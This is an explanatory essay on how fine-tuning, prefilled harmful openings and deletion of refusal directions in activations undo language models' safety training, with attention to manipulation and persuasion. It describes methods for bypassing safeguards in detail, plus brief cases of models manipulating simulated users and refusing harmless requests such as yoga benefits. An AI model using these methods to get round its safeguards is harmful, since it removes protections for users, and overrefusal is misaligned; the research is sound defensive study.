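# How Easily Fine-Tuning and Jailbreaks Remove an AI Model's Restraint from Manipulation

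## Persuasive skill, trained restraint and what counts as removal

Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to text. If someone asks an assistant for a fundraising letter for a food bank, it will write a competent one that describes a single family instead of citing a statistic and mentions a matching gift that expires on Friday. The company behind the model has also trained it not to use those techniques on the person who asked for the letter. When that person later wants advice about a loan or an election, the model should lay out the considerations and leave the decision to them.

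This kind of training may leave the model's persuasive skill intact and change only when the model uses it. If so, other people could remove the restraint with a prompt or a short round of retraining, and the model would still be skilled at manipulation.

### How a model comes to have both

Text enters and leaves a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that training changes.

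In pretraining, developers train a model on an enormous body of text, adjusting its weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The text includes sales copy, sermons and campaign speeches, so a model that predicts it well has learned a good deal about how persuasive writing works. At this point the model does little but continue text. Post-training turns it into an assistant with set behavior. Developers train it on examples of good replies, then reward the replies that people or other models rate highly. The model's habits of refusal and its restraint from manipulation come mainly from post-training.

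After a developer has trained a model, other people can change its behavior through fine-tuning or jailbreaks. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples, and businesses routinely use it to adapt a model to their work. It requires either the model's weights, which some developers publish, or a fine-tuning service that the developer sells. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. It leaves the weights unchanged, and anyone with access to a chat window can try one.

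OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes the behavior the company trains its models for. It says a model should write a persuasive speech for an election candidate on request. The model should decline to write a letter that plays on a particular neighbor's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, and should offer an untargeted letter instead. Both tasks draw on much the same ability. OpenAI also accepts that a model will sometimes give information under one framing that it would refuse under another. For example, it can tell a shopkeeper about common shoplifting methods but should not give tips to someone who wants to get away with shoplifting. Rules like these govern how a model uses its abilities but don't remove them.

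They are also targets that a trained model can miss. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that training lags behind the written rules and can never cover every situation. A model can also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. It might, for example, learn to refuse manipulation requests that resemble the ones in its training without learning anything more general about how to treat people.

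### Skill, propensity and attempts

Persuasive skill is how much a model can change people's beliefs or choices when it tries. Propensity is how often it does something in given circumstances. Restraint here means a trained propensity not to use a skill the model has. How often a model tries to persuade doesn't show how skilled it is, since a clumsy model may try at every opportunity and a very skilled one may hardly ever try.

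Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, define a persuasion attempt as any content with the apparent goal of shaping someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, "regardless of the attempt's success". They measured attempts because a message that fails with one listener may work on another, and a model can easily produce messages in bulk. The attempt rate, the share of conversations in which a model tries to persuade as instructed, is therefore a fair measure of whether safeguards work.

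Counting how often a model tries to persuade is a poor measure of skill, because a weak argument counts as much as a strong one. A model that changes nobody's mind in a test may lack the skill or may have held back, so a researcher who wants to measure skill has to make sure the model is trying.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Persuasion covers any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), treats manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion. Rational persuasion has open goals and uses relevant facts and sound reasons, so it succeeds only if the case survives the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation influences people "by deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason", for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting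 the facts. On this view, even a failed attempt does some harm because it disrespects the person's ability to decide. A successful attempt that leaves the person worse off does further harm.

The DeepMind researchers say that manipulation produces a "faulty mental state" in its target. They take the phrase from the philosopher Robert Noggle, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026). His earlier paper *Manipulative Actions* (1996) had already compared beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings. A belief should be true and relevant, a desire should fit what the person thinks there is most reason to do, and an emotion should suit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to move one of these levers away from its ideal setting.

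Nagging and emotional blackmail fit this account less well, because someone who gives in to a sulking friend may not believe anything false. Noggle's more recent theory treats manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, and it also counts giving in against one's own better judgment as a mistake. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Noggle leaves open whether this broader view of mistakes will convince people and points to doubts raised by the philosopher Shlomo Cohen.

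Three hard cases test the line.

In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) imagines Anna arguing with Bob about abortion. Anna sincerely believes her conclusion, and every fact she offers is true. But she withholds a true fact about fetal development that Bob would count against her position, because she thinks it would mislead him. Breakey calls this manipulation, provided that Bob has no compelling reason to expect the omission. Jurors expect lawyers to leave things out, customers expect the same of salespeople, and readers of a fundraising letter know that the charity wants money. A person who asks an assistant for advice has no such warning, so the same accurate paragraph can be acceptable in the letter and manipulative in the chat. Lack of space partly excuses an omission, and Breakey doesn't object to a short answer that leads with its strongest points, but the excuse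 weakens as a conversation goes on.

Advocacy can still be manipulative. One of Noggle's examples of manipulation is a charity appeal that leaves out how much of each donation goes to overhead, including large salaries for the people who run the charity. Even a reader who expects a one-sided letter can come away with a false idea of where the money goes.

Fear is harder to classify from the words alone. Noggle argues that someone who describes starving children in vivid detail, so that the listener gives their suffering its proper weight, has not manipulated the listener. By the same reasoning, a model does not manipulate a user with crushing chest pain by alarming them into calling an ambulance. The same sentences would be manipulative if the model used them to sell a supplement to a healthy user, because the fear would not fit the facts. In 1996 Noggle argued against defining manipulation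 by any list of techniques, because the same technique can be manipulation in one setting and honest counsel in another. Akbulut and colleagues estimate how manipulative a model is by counting eight kinds of cue in its replies, including appeals to fear and appeals to guilt. This count is a usable proxy, but it may include some warranted alarm.

The publisher's summary of *Manipulation* (Noggle, 2025) lists flattery with gaslighting and nagging as ordinary forms of manipulation. Under the 1996 test, praise is innocent, however pleasant, unless the speaker thinks it is undeserved and is therefore trying to plant a false belief. Cohen, by contrast, counts soothing someone's insecurities to keep a conversation smooth as manipulation, but says this sort is usually harmless. Flattery from an assistant can have more serious consequences, since a user who is told that a weak business plan is brilliant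 may put savings into it.

AI companies do not restrain all of these things equally. OpenAI lists avoiding sycophancy (flattery and agreement for their own sake) among the default behaviors that users and developers can override, but neither can override its rule against targeted political manipulation. A user who asks for flattery and gets it has therefore changed a setting that OpenAI left adjustable, not removed a safeguard.

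Noggle's 1996 definition of manipulation is awkward to apply to a language model because it depends on what the influencer believes to be the ideal settings for a person's beliefs, desires and emotions, just as lying depends on what the liar believes. Whether a model has such beliefs about its user is an open question. A workable definition for models is influence that works by subverting a person's reasoning or autonomy. An observer can judge this from the conversation and the facts without first deciding what the model intended.

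### What "removed" can mean

To say that someone has removed a model's restraint can mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The behavior may return under some input. Researchers show this by keeping the weights fixed and comparing the attempt rate with and without the input. One success proves that the behavior can be elicited, but how easily depends on how many inputs the testers had to try and whether the one that worked also works on other topics.

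The behavior may return after a little training. Researchers again measure the attempt rate before and after, along with the number of examples and the amount of computation the change took. But models learn new behavior from examples, so a fine-tuned model that manipulates may have learned to do so from the fine-tuning. To show that training uncovered something already present, researchers need a comparison, for example with a similar model that never had the behavior and takes longer to acquire it. Manipulation that appears after fine-tuning on material with no manipulation in it would also be strong evidence.

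Finally, the behavior may return with the model's persuasive skill intact. Attempt rates cannot show this. Researchers have to measure how far people's beliefs or choices move after they talk with an unguarded model, meaning a version whose safety training someone has largely undone. The natural comparison is the original model arguing for the same position, on a subject where its training allows it to argue at full strength. Otherwise the original would be less persuasive simply because it was holding back.

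Skill is the hardest of these to test on the topics where it matters most. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so their participants made small decisions about invented investment funds and food supplements. Kowal and colleagues wanted to cover topics as extreme as recruitment to terrorism, so they used a second model as the listener. This made the study possible, but it can't show how a person would respond. Direct evidence about undiminished skill will therefore come mostly from mild topics.

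These findings need not occur together. A jailbreak might produce willing but rambling replies, and crude retraining could restore willingness while damaging the model's ability to argue. The worry that restraint is a removable layer is justified only if the model keeps its full persuasive skill and a prompt or further training can easily bring the manipulation back.

### Refusing to persuade and not manipulating

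A model asked to write the letter about John either helps or refuses, and a tester can count the refusals. OpenAI also wants its models to avoid "steering users with an agenda" and to help people make their own best decisions. That has to hold even in conversations where nobody has mentioned persuasion. If a user asks which of two treatments to choose, restraint depends on how the model writes the whole answer, including which facts it selects, how much urgency it conveys and whether it flatters the user. The model answers either way, so counting refusals doesn't measure this kind of restraint.

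A common commercial arrangement falls between these cases. A business instructs a model to persuade whoever is chatting with it, so the person at risk is not the one who gave the instruction. Kowal and colleagues tested a similar arrangement and found that many models frequently tried to talk a simulated user into harmful acts that models always refused to assist with directly.

Both kinds of restraint can also apply to the same request. OpenAI gives the example of a 41-year-old father of two who plans to vote for a certain candidate and asks the model to change his mind. He is the target of the persuasion and has consented to it. The model should still offer only information and general arguments that aren't tailored to him, because otherwise anyone could get a tailored message by posing as the person they wanted to influence.

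The worry about manipulation covers both a model's refusal of manipulative requests and its honesty when it gives users ordinary advice. Most of the evidence on removing safeguards concerns refusal, which is easy to provoke and score. That evidence applies to ordinary advice only as far as both kinds of restraint depend on the same changes to the model, and they may not. A model that no longer refuses anything might still give honest advice unless instructed otherwise, and a model that refuses every request for a manipulative letter might still flatter its own users.

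## Where in a response safety training changes the model

When a model refuses a request, it usually does so in its first few words. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training may mainly change the first few tokens of a reply and leave the model's later behavior close to what it was before. The paper calls this shallow safety alignment. If restraint from manipulation works the same way, the model can still manipulate once a reply gets past those first tokens without a refusal.

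### Comparing two models token by token

For both Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, Qi and colleagues compared the base model, which has only been pretrained, with the aligned model, the assistant made from it by post-training. They paired each of 330 harmful instructions from a test set with a harmful answer generated by a model whose safeguards no longer worked. They then went through each answer one token at a time, giving both versions the text so far and comparing their probabilities for the next token. Because both versions are given the same text, any difference in their predictions comes from post-training.

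The measure they used is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. If P(v) is the probability that the aligned model gives to token v, and Q(v) is the base model's, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) · ln(P(v) / Q(v)),

where the sum runs over every token that could come next. The unit is the nat.

An invented example shows how much larger the divergence can be at the first token than later in a response. Suppose each token has only two options, a particular word or anything else. At the first token, the aligned model gives a refusal word a probability of 0.96 and the base model gives it 0.05. The divergence is 0.96 · ln(0.96/0.05) + 0.04 · ln(0.04/0.95), or about 2.7 nats. Forty tokens into a harmful answer, the aligned model gives some ordinary word a probability of 0.60 and the base model gives it 0.62. The same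 formula now yields less than 0.001 nats, because the two models' predictions are nearly identical at that token.

Qi and colleagues found that KL divergence in both model families was much higher over the first few tokens than later. They concluded that safety training mostly changes how the model begins a response.

That conclusion depends on looking at one token at a time. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, repeated the measurement on the newer Llama 3.1 8B and found a difference of about 1.8 nats per token at early positions and 0.5 at late ones. At those rates, the first five tokens contribute 9 nats and twenty later tokens contribute 10. Since replies often run to hundreds of tokens, most of the total difference between these two models could well come after the opening.

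It isn't clear how much of this later difference has to do with safety. Bach and colleagues found that the tokens the base model favored more than the aligned model did were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. The base model was Llama 3.1 and the aligned model was Llama 3, so some of the difference may also come from the change of version. The safest reading is that the two models differ most sharply at the opening of a response, and that later positions hold many small differences that nobody has explained.

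### How much the opening decides

In Qi and colleagues' tests, each model began nearly all its refusals with the same few words. Llama's assistant version used "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma's used "I am unable" in 96.7%.

To test what these phrases do, the researchers placed them at the start of replies from the base models, which had no safety training. The Llama base model gave a harmful answer to 68.6% of the instructions without a set opening, but to only 2.1% when its reply had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. This was the most effective of the five openings tested. With the least effective, the rate was 16.4% for Llama and 14.1% for Gemma. Even so, a few opening words produced most of the reduction in harmful answers that post-training produces on this test.

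In ordinary text, people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to give the instructions, and a base model learns this pattern in pretraining. Safety training can therefore take a shortcut and only make the refusal phrase likely, because the base model already tends to continue that phrase with a refusal.

When the aligned models' replies began with part of a harmful answer instead of a refusal, the share that continued harmfully rose from near zero to over half.

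Normal testing would miss the problem because the model looks perfectly safe when it begins its own replies. The probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Training can therefore reduce the whole answer's probability to zero by reducing only the first token's probability to zero, even if the model would still be certain to finish the answer once given that token. Qi and colleagues also found that harmful fine-tuning changes the opening tokens most, which may help explain how quickly it undoes safety training.

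The experiment with refusal phrases shows that opening a response with one is enough to make a base model look safe, but a developer's safety training might change more than the opening. The evidence that it changed little else comes from the KL measurements, which are ambiguous about later tokens, and from how readily the aligned models continued harmful text.

### Why training would stop at the opening

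Qi and colleagues argue that safety training is shallow because the model rarely encounters replies that begin harmfully. In supervised training, the model imitates people's replies, and people don't naturally write half of a dangerous recipe and then refuse to continue. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, but a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never starts a harmful reply, so it is almost never penalized for continuing one.

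Developers train models on entire refusals, hundreds of tokens long, but the later tokens teach the model very little. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that this is because the base model can already predict them. In supervised training, the push on the correct token's score equals one minus the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.05 at the start of a refusal, the push is 0.95, but if it then gives the next word a probability of 0.99, the push is only 0.01 and the model learns almost nothing from that word.

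Lyu and colleagues turn this into a theorem. It assumes "autoregressive consistency", meaning that beyond some position in every training reply, the base model gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small. At those positions, the effect of changing the weights on the predictions is then smaller than C·√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the weights can move the model's raw scores. They show that this stays approximately true from one training step to the next, so predictions late in the reply end up close to where they began.

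The theorem also assumes that the relevant derivatives stay within fixed bounds and that the training is either supervised or direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. It therefore does not cover reinforcement learning on the model's own replies. The training steps must be small, and the more steps there are, the smaller each must be, so the theorem applies only to training that moves the weights a limited distance in total.

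The assumption of near-certainty is the most doubtful. Lyu and colleagues measured the next-token probabilities of two Llama base models on refusals and harmful answers. The probability rose sharply after the first few positions but leveled off at around 0.5. They point out that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings would do, and present the measurement only as support for a "soft" version of the assumption. But at 0.5 the push on a token is still half its maximum, so the mechanism probably weakens learning later in a refusal without coming close to stopping it.

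Bach and colleagues propose more broadly that the training signal fades with position, whatever the text contains. They give two reasons. First, a later token depends on a longer stretch of context, which dilutes the signal on its way back to the weights. Second, an early token influences every prediction after it, so the weights behind it receive corrections from more later parts of the reply than the weights behind a late token do.

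These explanations fit the same charts but make different predictions about manipulation. If the training material is the cause, restraint will last as far into a response as it does in the training examples. If predictability is the cause, honest advice should be easier than refusal to train beyond the opening of a reply, because the opening of an advice reply determines very little of what follows. If Bach and colleagues are right, restraint will be weaker toward the end of a long reply, whatever the model is learning.

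Evidence from another kind of training counts somewhat against this last prediction. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares language models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The training altered relatively few tokens, and the average change peaked both early and late in the answer. A signal that always faded with position should not produce a late peak. This doesn't refute the account for refusals, because the study involved reasoning rather than safety and reinforcement learning rather than imitation, but it suggests that position alone doesn't determine how far into a response training can change the model.

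### Training the later part of a reply

If safety training is shallow because of its data, developers can change the data. Qi and colleagues tried this by giving Llama's assistant version a short round of extra training on "recovery examples", in which a reply begins with part of a harmful answer and then switches abruptly to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's usefulness. Ordinary training data lacked recovery examples because such text is unnatural.

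The retrained model diverged more from the base model at later tokens, as intended. When a harmful answer was already under way, the original model went on to produce harmful content in 42% to 57% of cases, and the retrained model did so in 3% to 5%. The retrained model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Other attacks also became less effective, though one kind that had worked 36.5% of the time still worked 18.4% of the time, and deliberate fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo the model's safety training.

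Training can extend safety deeper into a response, but the model may learn this only for situations like those in training. Lyu and colleagues found that harmful text appearing partway through a refusal could derail aligned models more than 75% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with theories in which a model never leaves refusal once it enters it, such as the idealized model in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (2025), which calls refusal an "absorbing" state. Training on recovery examples reduced these failures to between 18% and 34%, depending on the length of the harmful text. Training that varied the text's position and focused on the positions where the model was weakest reduced them to between 3% and 6%. Lyu and colleagues conclude that extending refusal further from the start is not enough, and that a model should learn to break off harmful text wherever it occurs.

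Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested much longer harmful beginnings in *Any-Depth Alignment*, and similarly argue that deeper training "merely pushes the failure point deeper". On one set of requests, several models went from refusing nearly everything to refusing less than 10% once the response began with 25 tokens of a harmful answer. Models with recovery training did better, but after 500 tokens they refused only about 40% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers consider strongly and deeply aligned, refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 tokens.

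Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't change the model's weights. Chat software puts a marker before each reply to show where the assistant's turn begins. When the researchers inserted this marker again at intervals during a reply, the models often refused, as if they were starting a new reply. This brought Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate back above 95%, even after 500 tokens of harmful text. In models whose internal states the researchers could read, a simple classifier applied at the inserted marker caught nearly all harmful replies, up to 2,500 tokens in.

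The classifier's success complicates the claim that safety is only a surface layer, because the model's internal states contained information about whether the reply was harmful throughout, even as the model kept writing it. Shallow training had limited only how the model used that information. The remedy is less reassuring about the removal of safeguards, because the software that inserts the marker is separate from the model, and someone running published weights can leave it out.

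Ordinary preference training can also go deeper if developers order the examples better. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) sorted pairs of safe and unsafe replies from easy to hard. A pair counted as easy if the untrained model's answer resembled the safe reply more than the unsafe one. They then trained the model in three stages, measuring progress in each against the model from the stage before.

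Suppression, the drop in the log-probability of each token in an unsafe reply after training, measures how far into a response the training changes the model. Across whole replies, the staged method produced about three times as much suppression as standard DPO. At token positions 20 to 100, well past any refusal phrase, suppression averaged 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged method. On a natural-log scale, a drop of 3.3 makes a token about 27 times less likely, and a drop of 9.0 makes it about 8,000 times less likely.

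Even standard DPO made unsafe tokens 27 times less likely deep in the reply, which suggests that it changes more than the opening. But Kumar and colleagues began with models whose built-in safeguards had been removed, and they measured how much less likely specific unsafe wordings became, not how much whole distributions changed, so their results don't directly contradict the KL charts. Making unsafe wordings less likely also didn't make the models reliably safe, since a harmful opening still succeeded 15% to 29% of the time after staged training, compared with 34% to 60% after standard DPO.

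Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, accept that a short stretch of text determines the reply and try to make better use of it. Their model begins each turn by writing a brief assessment of what the user wants, then writes a decision to comply or refuse, and then answers. During training, they rewarded the model for reaching the right decision at the end of a conversation. In their KL measurements, the change from this training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades during the answer.

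Across five sets of conversations designed to lead a model astray gradually, the share of safe replies from Llama 3.1 8B rose from 59.9% to 90.4%. When the researchers dropped the decision line and kept the assessment, safety fell on every test, so the written commitment seems to account for most of the improvement. On one test of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, the added caution raised wrongful refusals from 10.0% to 20.4%. The model also remained much weaker against attacks written by people, giving safe replies to 58.5% of them.

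*SAVeR²* (2026) reports a similar pattern in newer models that reason before answering. On safety questions, their divergence from the base model stays high through both the reasoning and the final answer, while on general questions it stays very low. *Beyond Safe Data* (summer 2026) still describes genuinely deep alignment as an open challenge and proposes starting during pretraining instead. Safety training can affect more than the first few tokens of a response, but it tends to stop there unless developers use methods that extend it further. Those methods reduce failures without eliminating them.

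Low divergence on general questions may be a drawback when the aim is to prevent manipulation, though it is normally a good sign because it means that safety training hasn't damaged the model's other abilities. Which loan to take is a general question, for example, and a method that leaves the answer unchanged won't remove any manipulation in it. Ma and colleagues' design has a related gap because it assesses the user's intentions, but when a model pressures an innocent user, the problem is in the model's answer.

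### Persuasion without a stock opening

Refusing to write a manipulative letter is much like refusing any other request, in that the model can decline with a stock phrase. The findings about shallow alignment give good reason to suspect that if the letter were already begun, the model would tend to continue it.

Giving advice without manipulation differs from refusing because no opening phrase commits the model to being honest or manipulative. Suppose a user asks whether to combine several debts into one loan. An honest reply and a manipulative one could both begin, "That depends on the interest rates you're paying now." The honest reply then mentions the arrangement fee, while the manipulative one leaves it out, or adds in the fourth paragraph that rates are about to jump when nothing suggests they will. The shortcut that Qi and colleagues found for refusals therefore isn't available here.

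Training for general quality seems to draw heavily on the early part of replies, but not just on the first words. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, a separate study with a different lead author, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict which of two replies people would prefer. On one dataset, a model that saw only the first 40% of each reply reached 76.4% accuracy on a standard test, slightly better than the 75.9% from full replies. With only the first quarter, accuracy fell to 69.9%, so part of the signal lies well beyond the opening. Even where early text is enough to predict which reply is better overall, a developer who trained on shortened replies would never penalize a false deadline in the last paragraph, because it would have been cut off.

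Nobody appears to have published a token-by-token comparison of aligned and base models on persuasion or manipulation. The cue counts by Akbulut and colleagues can't show at which tokens training changed the model's probabilities.

The closest study of timing looks at whole turns of a conversation. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal states, to judge whether the listener had been persuaded. The probes were most accurate well after the first turn, around the middle turns when one person asked another to donate to charity and in the last one or two turns when language models generated the conversation. But the probes respond partly to what the listener writes. In one conversation, the estimate dropped when the listener flatly refused, then rose again at a friendly goodbye. The study also didn't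 compare aligned and base versions of a model, so it can't show where safety training has its effects.

Work on related traits suggests how to run the missing experiment. For sycophancy, *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) describes a way to find the exact words in which a reply takes a stance and examine the model's internal states at those tokens. For factual accuracy, *Features as Rewards* (2026) computes the KL divergence separately for supported and unsupported claims, wherever they appear in the reply. A researcher could similarly mark unwarranted urgency, flattery and false claims, then check whether post-training changed the model more at those points than elsewhere. For flattery, the changes may be closer to the start of the reply than for other kinds of manipulation, since praise often comes first.

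Even this method would miss omissions, because when a response leaves out a fee, there are no tokens to mark. The model could have mentioned the fee at many places, and training might raise the chance of a mention only slightly at each. If the aligned and base models differed by 0.02 nats at each of 300 tokens, the differences would add up to 6 nats, more than twice the 2.7 nats in the refusal-word example, but a chart of divergence by position would show a nearly flat line close to zero.

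## What changing a model's internal activations does to refusal and persuasion

Comparing next-token probabilities shows where in a reply training changed a model's predictions. To find out what inside the model is responsible, researchers alter its internal activations while it runs and observe its replies. If a small alteration switches off a safeguard and leaves everything else working, the safeguard is a separable part of the model's behavior. Researchers have come close to showing this for refusals of harmful requests. The results for persuasion are weaker, and some don't fit the pattern found for refusal.

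### Activations and directions

While a model processes text, it represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Each of the model's many layers takes in the list, adds something to it and passes it on. The final version determines the probabilities for the next token.

Just as a list of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper, a list of thousands marks a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many researchers suspect that models represent features such as sentiment or topic as directions in this space. The further a point lies along a feature's direction, the more strongly that feature is present.

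Suppose that a model had only two numbers per token, and that its activations averaged (4, 5) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the difference-in-means vector:

r = (4, 5) − (1, 1) = (3, 4).

Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the arrow of length one that points the same way is r̂ = (0.6, 0.8).

Now take a harmful request with activations x = (5, 5). Its component along r̂, meaning how far it lies in that direction, is 5 · 0.6 + 5 · 0.8 = 7. To delete this component, a researcher subtracts it:

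x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂ = (5, 5) − 7 · (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6).

This operation, called a projection, moves the point straight onto the line at right angles to r. A harmless request at (2, 1) has a component of 2 along r, and deleting it also gives (0.8, −0.6). The two requests differed only along r, so the deletion makes them identical in this tiny model. In a real model, they would still differ in thousands of other dimensions.

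Researchers can also add r to the harmless request, which gives (2, 1) + (3, 4) = (5, 5), the same point as the harmful request. Deleting and adding are both forms of steering, but deleting always sets the component along r to zero, while researchers can add as much of r as they like. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) notes that it is still unclear precisely why such simple arithmetic works.

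### One direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tried both operations on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a difference-in-means vector from its activations on harmful and harmless requests.

Normally the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. When the researchers deleted the direction, the models refused less often and produced unsafe replies. Llama-3 8B, for example, had refused to write a defamatory article about a US president's supposed heroin addiction, but now wrote it in the style of a tabloid exposé. When the researchers added the direction instead, the models refused more of 100 harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

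Deleting the direction tests whether a behavior depends on it, and adding it tests whether it is enough to produce the behavior. Both tests succeeded, so Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as necessary and sufficient for refusal.

The effect varied with the model and its instructions. On a second set of 159 harmful tasks, Llama-2 7B with the direction permanently deleted complied 79.9% of the time when given the request alone, but only 22.6% of the time when Meta's default instructions, which include safety guidelines, came first. Instructions therefore seem able to restore much of the refusal in a model without the direction, although further checks suggested that their wording didn't fully explain the difference. Qwen 7B, whose default instructions are minimal, complied at least 74% of the time with or without them.

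Deleting the refusal direction had little effect on most tests of ability. The main exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 61.1 to 52.8. When a more precisely fitted direction was deleted, the score fell only to 56.7, and across seven models the better fit reduced the loss by 40% on average. Some of the loss therefore came from an imprecise direction. The rest could have occurred because refusing and telling the truth partly share a mechanism, which would matter for honest advice, or only because any deletion disturbs a model slightly.

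### Several directions and a separate judgment of harm

Wollschläger and colleagues also challenged the idea that there is only one such direction. They searched for directions by their effect on refusal instead of averaging activations, and found cones of them. In two dimensions, a cone is the wedge between two arrows, and every arrow inside it is a mixture of those two. In a refusal cone, the mixtures also control refusal. All the models tested had cones of up to five dimensions, although more of the mixtures worked poorly as the number of dimensions rose. Larger models supported cones with more dimensions, perhaps because they use more numbers to represent each token. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model uses 5,120, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

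Five dimensions could still belong to one mechanism, because even perpendicular directions can affect each other as each layer computes from the output of earlier layers. Deleting one of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers. The researchers therefore adopted a stricter test, in which deleting either direction must leave the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions came close to passing. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting four or more of these together suppressed refusal better than deleting the difference-in-means direction, which suggests that several mechanisms contribute to refusal.

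A direction found by searching for effects might be one that the model never uses in practice. To check, Wollschläger and colleagues looked for inputs that weakened one of the independent directions. They found some, which shows that the model's ordinary processing of text can affect that direction. With those inputs, the model answered harmful requests 36% of the time.

The refusal direction could represent the model's assessment that a request is harmful, or just its tendency to decline. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), found signs of both at different points in the prompt. At the last token of the user's request, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model was about to answer it. At the end of the prompt, after the markers that chat software adds, they clustered by whether the model would refuse.

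To separate harmfulness from refusal, the researchers gave the model a harmless request and then asked whether the request could cause harm. The model normally answered "No". Pushing its activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

Zhao and colleagues concluded that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's assessment of harm. Their test isn't decisive, because "No" is also a refusal word. An intervention that only made refusal words more likely would produce the same answer whether or not the assessment had changed. In a LessWrong discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader raised the related point that answering "No" isn't declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may work in a shallow way, by directly prompting refusal tokens.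 This fits the evidence that safety training relies heavily on a reply's opening words.

Other results are stronger evidence that the harmfulness and refusal signals are separate. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high, and fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests left its harmfulness signal largely unchanged. A detector built on the harmfulness signal also caught 75% of harmful requests worded persuasively, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model made to screen for harmful content.

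### Refusing for different reasons

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to safety. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including refusals to write hate speech, to answer incomplete questions and to do things that require a body. Each kind had its own difference-in-means direction, and on Gemma 2 9B the angles between these directions were typically 53 to 66 degrees.

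Adding any of the eleven directions had much the same effect on how often the models refused. With any of them at full strength, Gemma refused at least 92% of both harmful and harmless requests. That similarity alone is weak evidence, because a model that refuses almost everything leaves no room for differences, but refusals of harmful and harmless requests also rose together at lower strengths. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal. One produced short, confused refusals, and another made the model stress that it wasn't human.

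Deleting directions separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. Deleting a safety direction suppressed refusals on safety grounds, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests they had refused for other reasons. On a mixed pool of harmful requests, deleting a direction taken from a single kind of refusal reversed at most 14.1% of Gemma's refusals, whereas deleting one averaged over all eleven kinds reversed 81.1%. Joad and colleagues interpret this as evidence that refusals have a shared core with more specialized parts around it. The finding may also help explain Arditi and colleagues' original result, because they drew their harmful requests from four test sets and so averaged over many kinds of harm.

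*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) examines how many directions in a model's activations someone needs to control refusal reliably. The paper defines this as the smallest number beyond which adding directions does little to improve either causing or suppressing refusal. One direction was enough for safety refusals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. Different methods of calculating it gave different directions that worked about equally well.

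They then told the models to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fusion. Deleting even five directions left Llama still refusing and made Qwen's replies incoherent. Deleting the safety direction also did little to stop these refusals.

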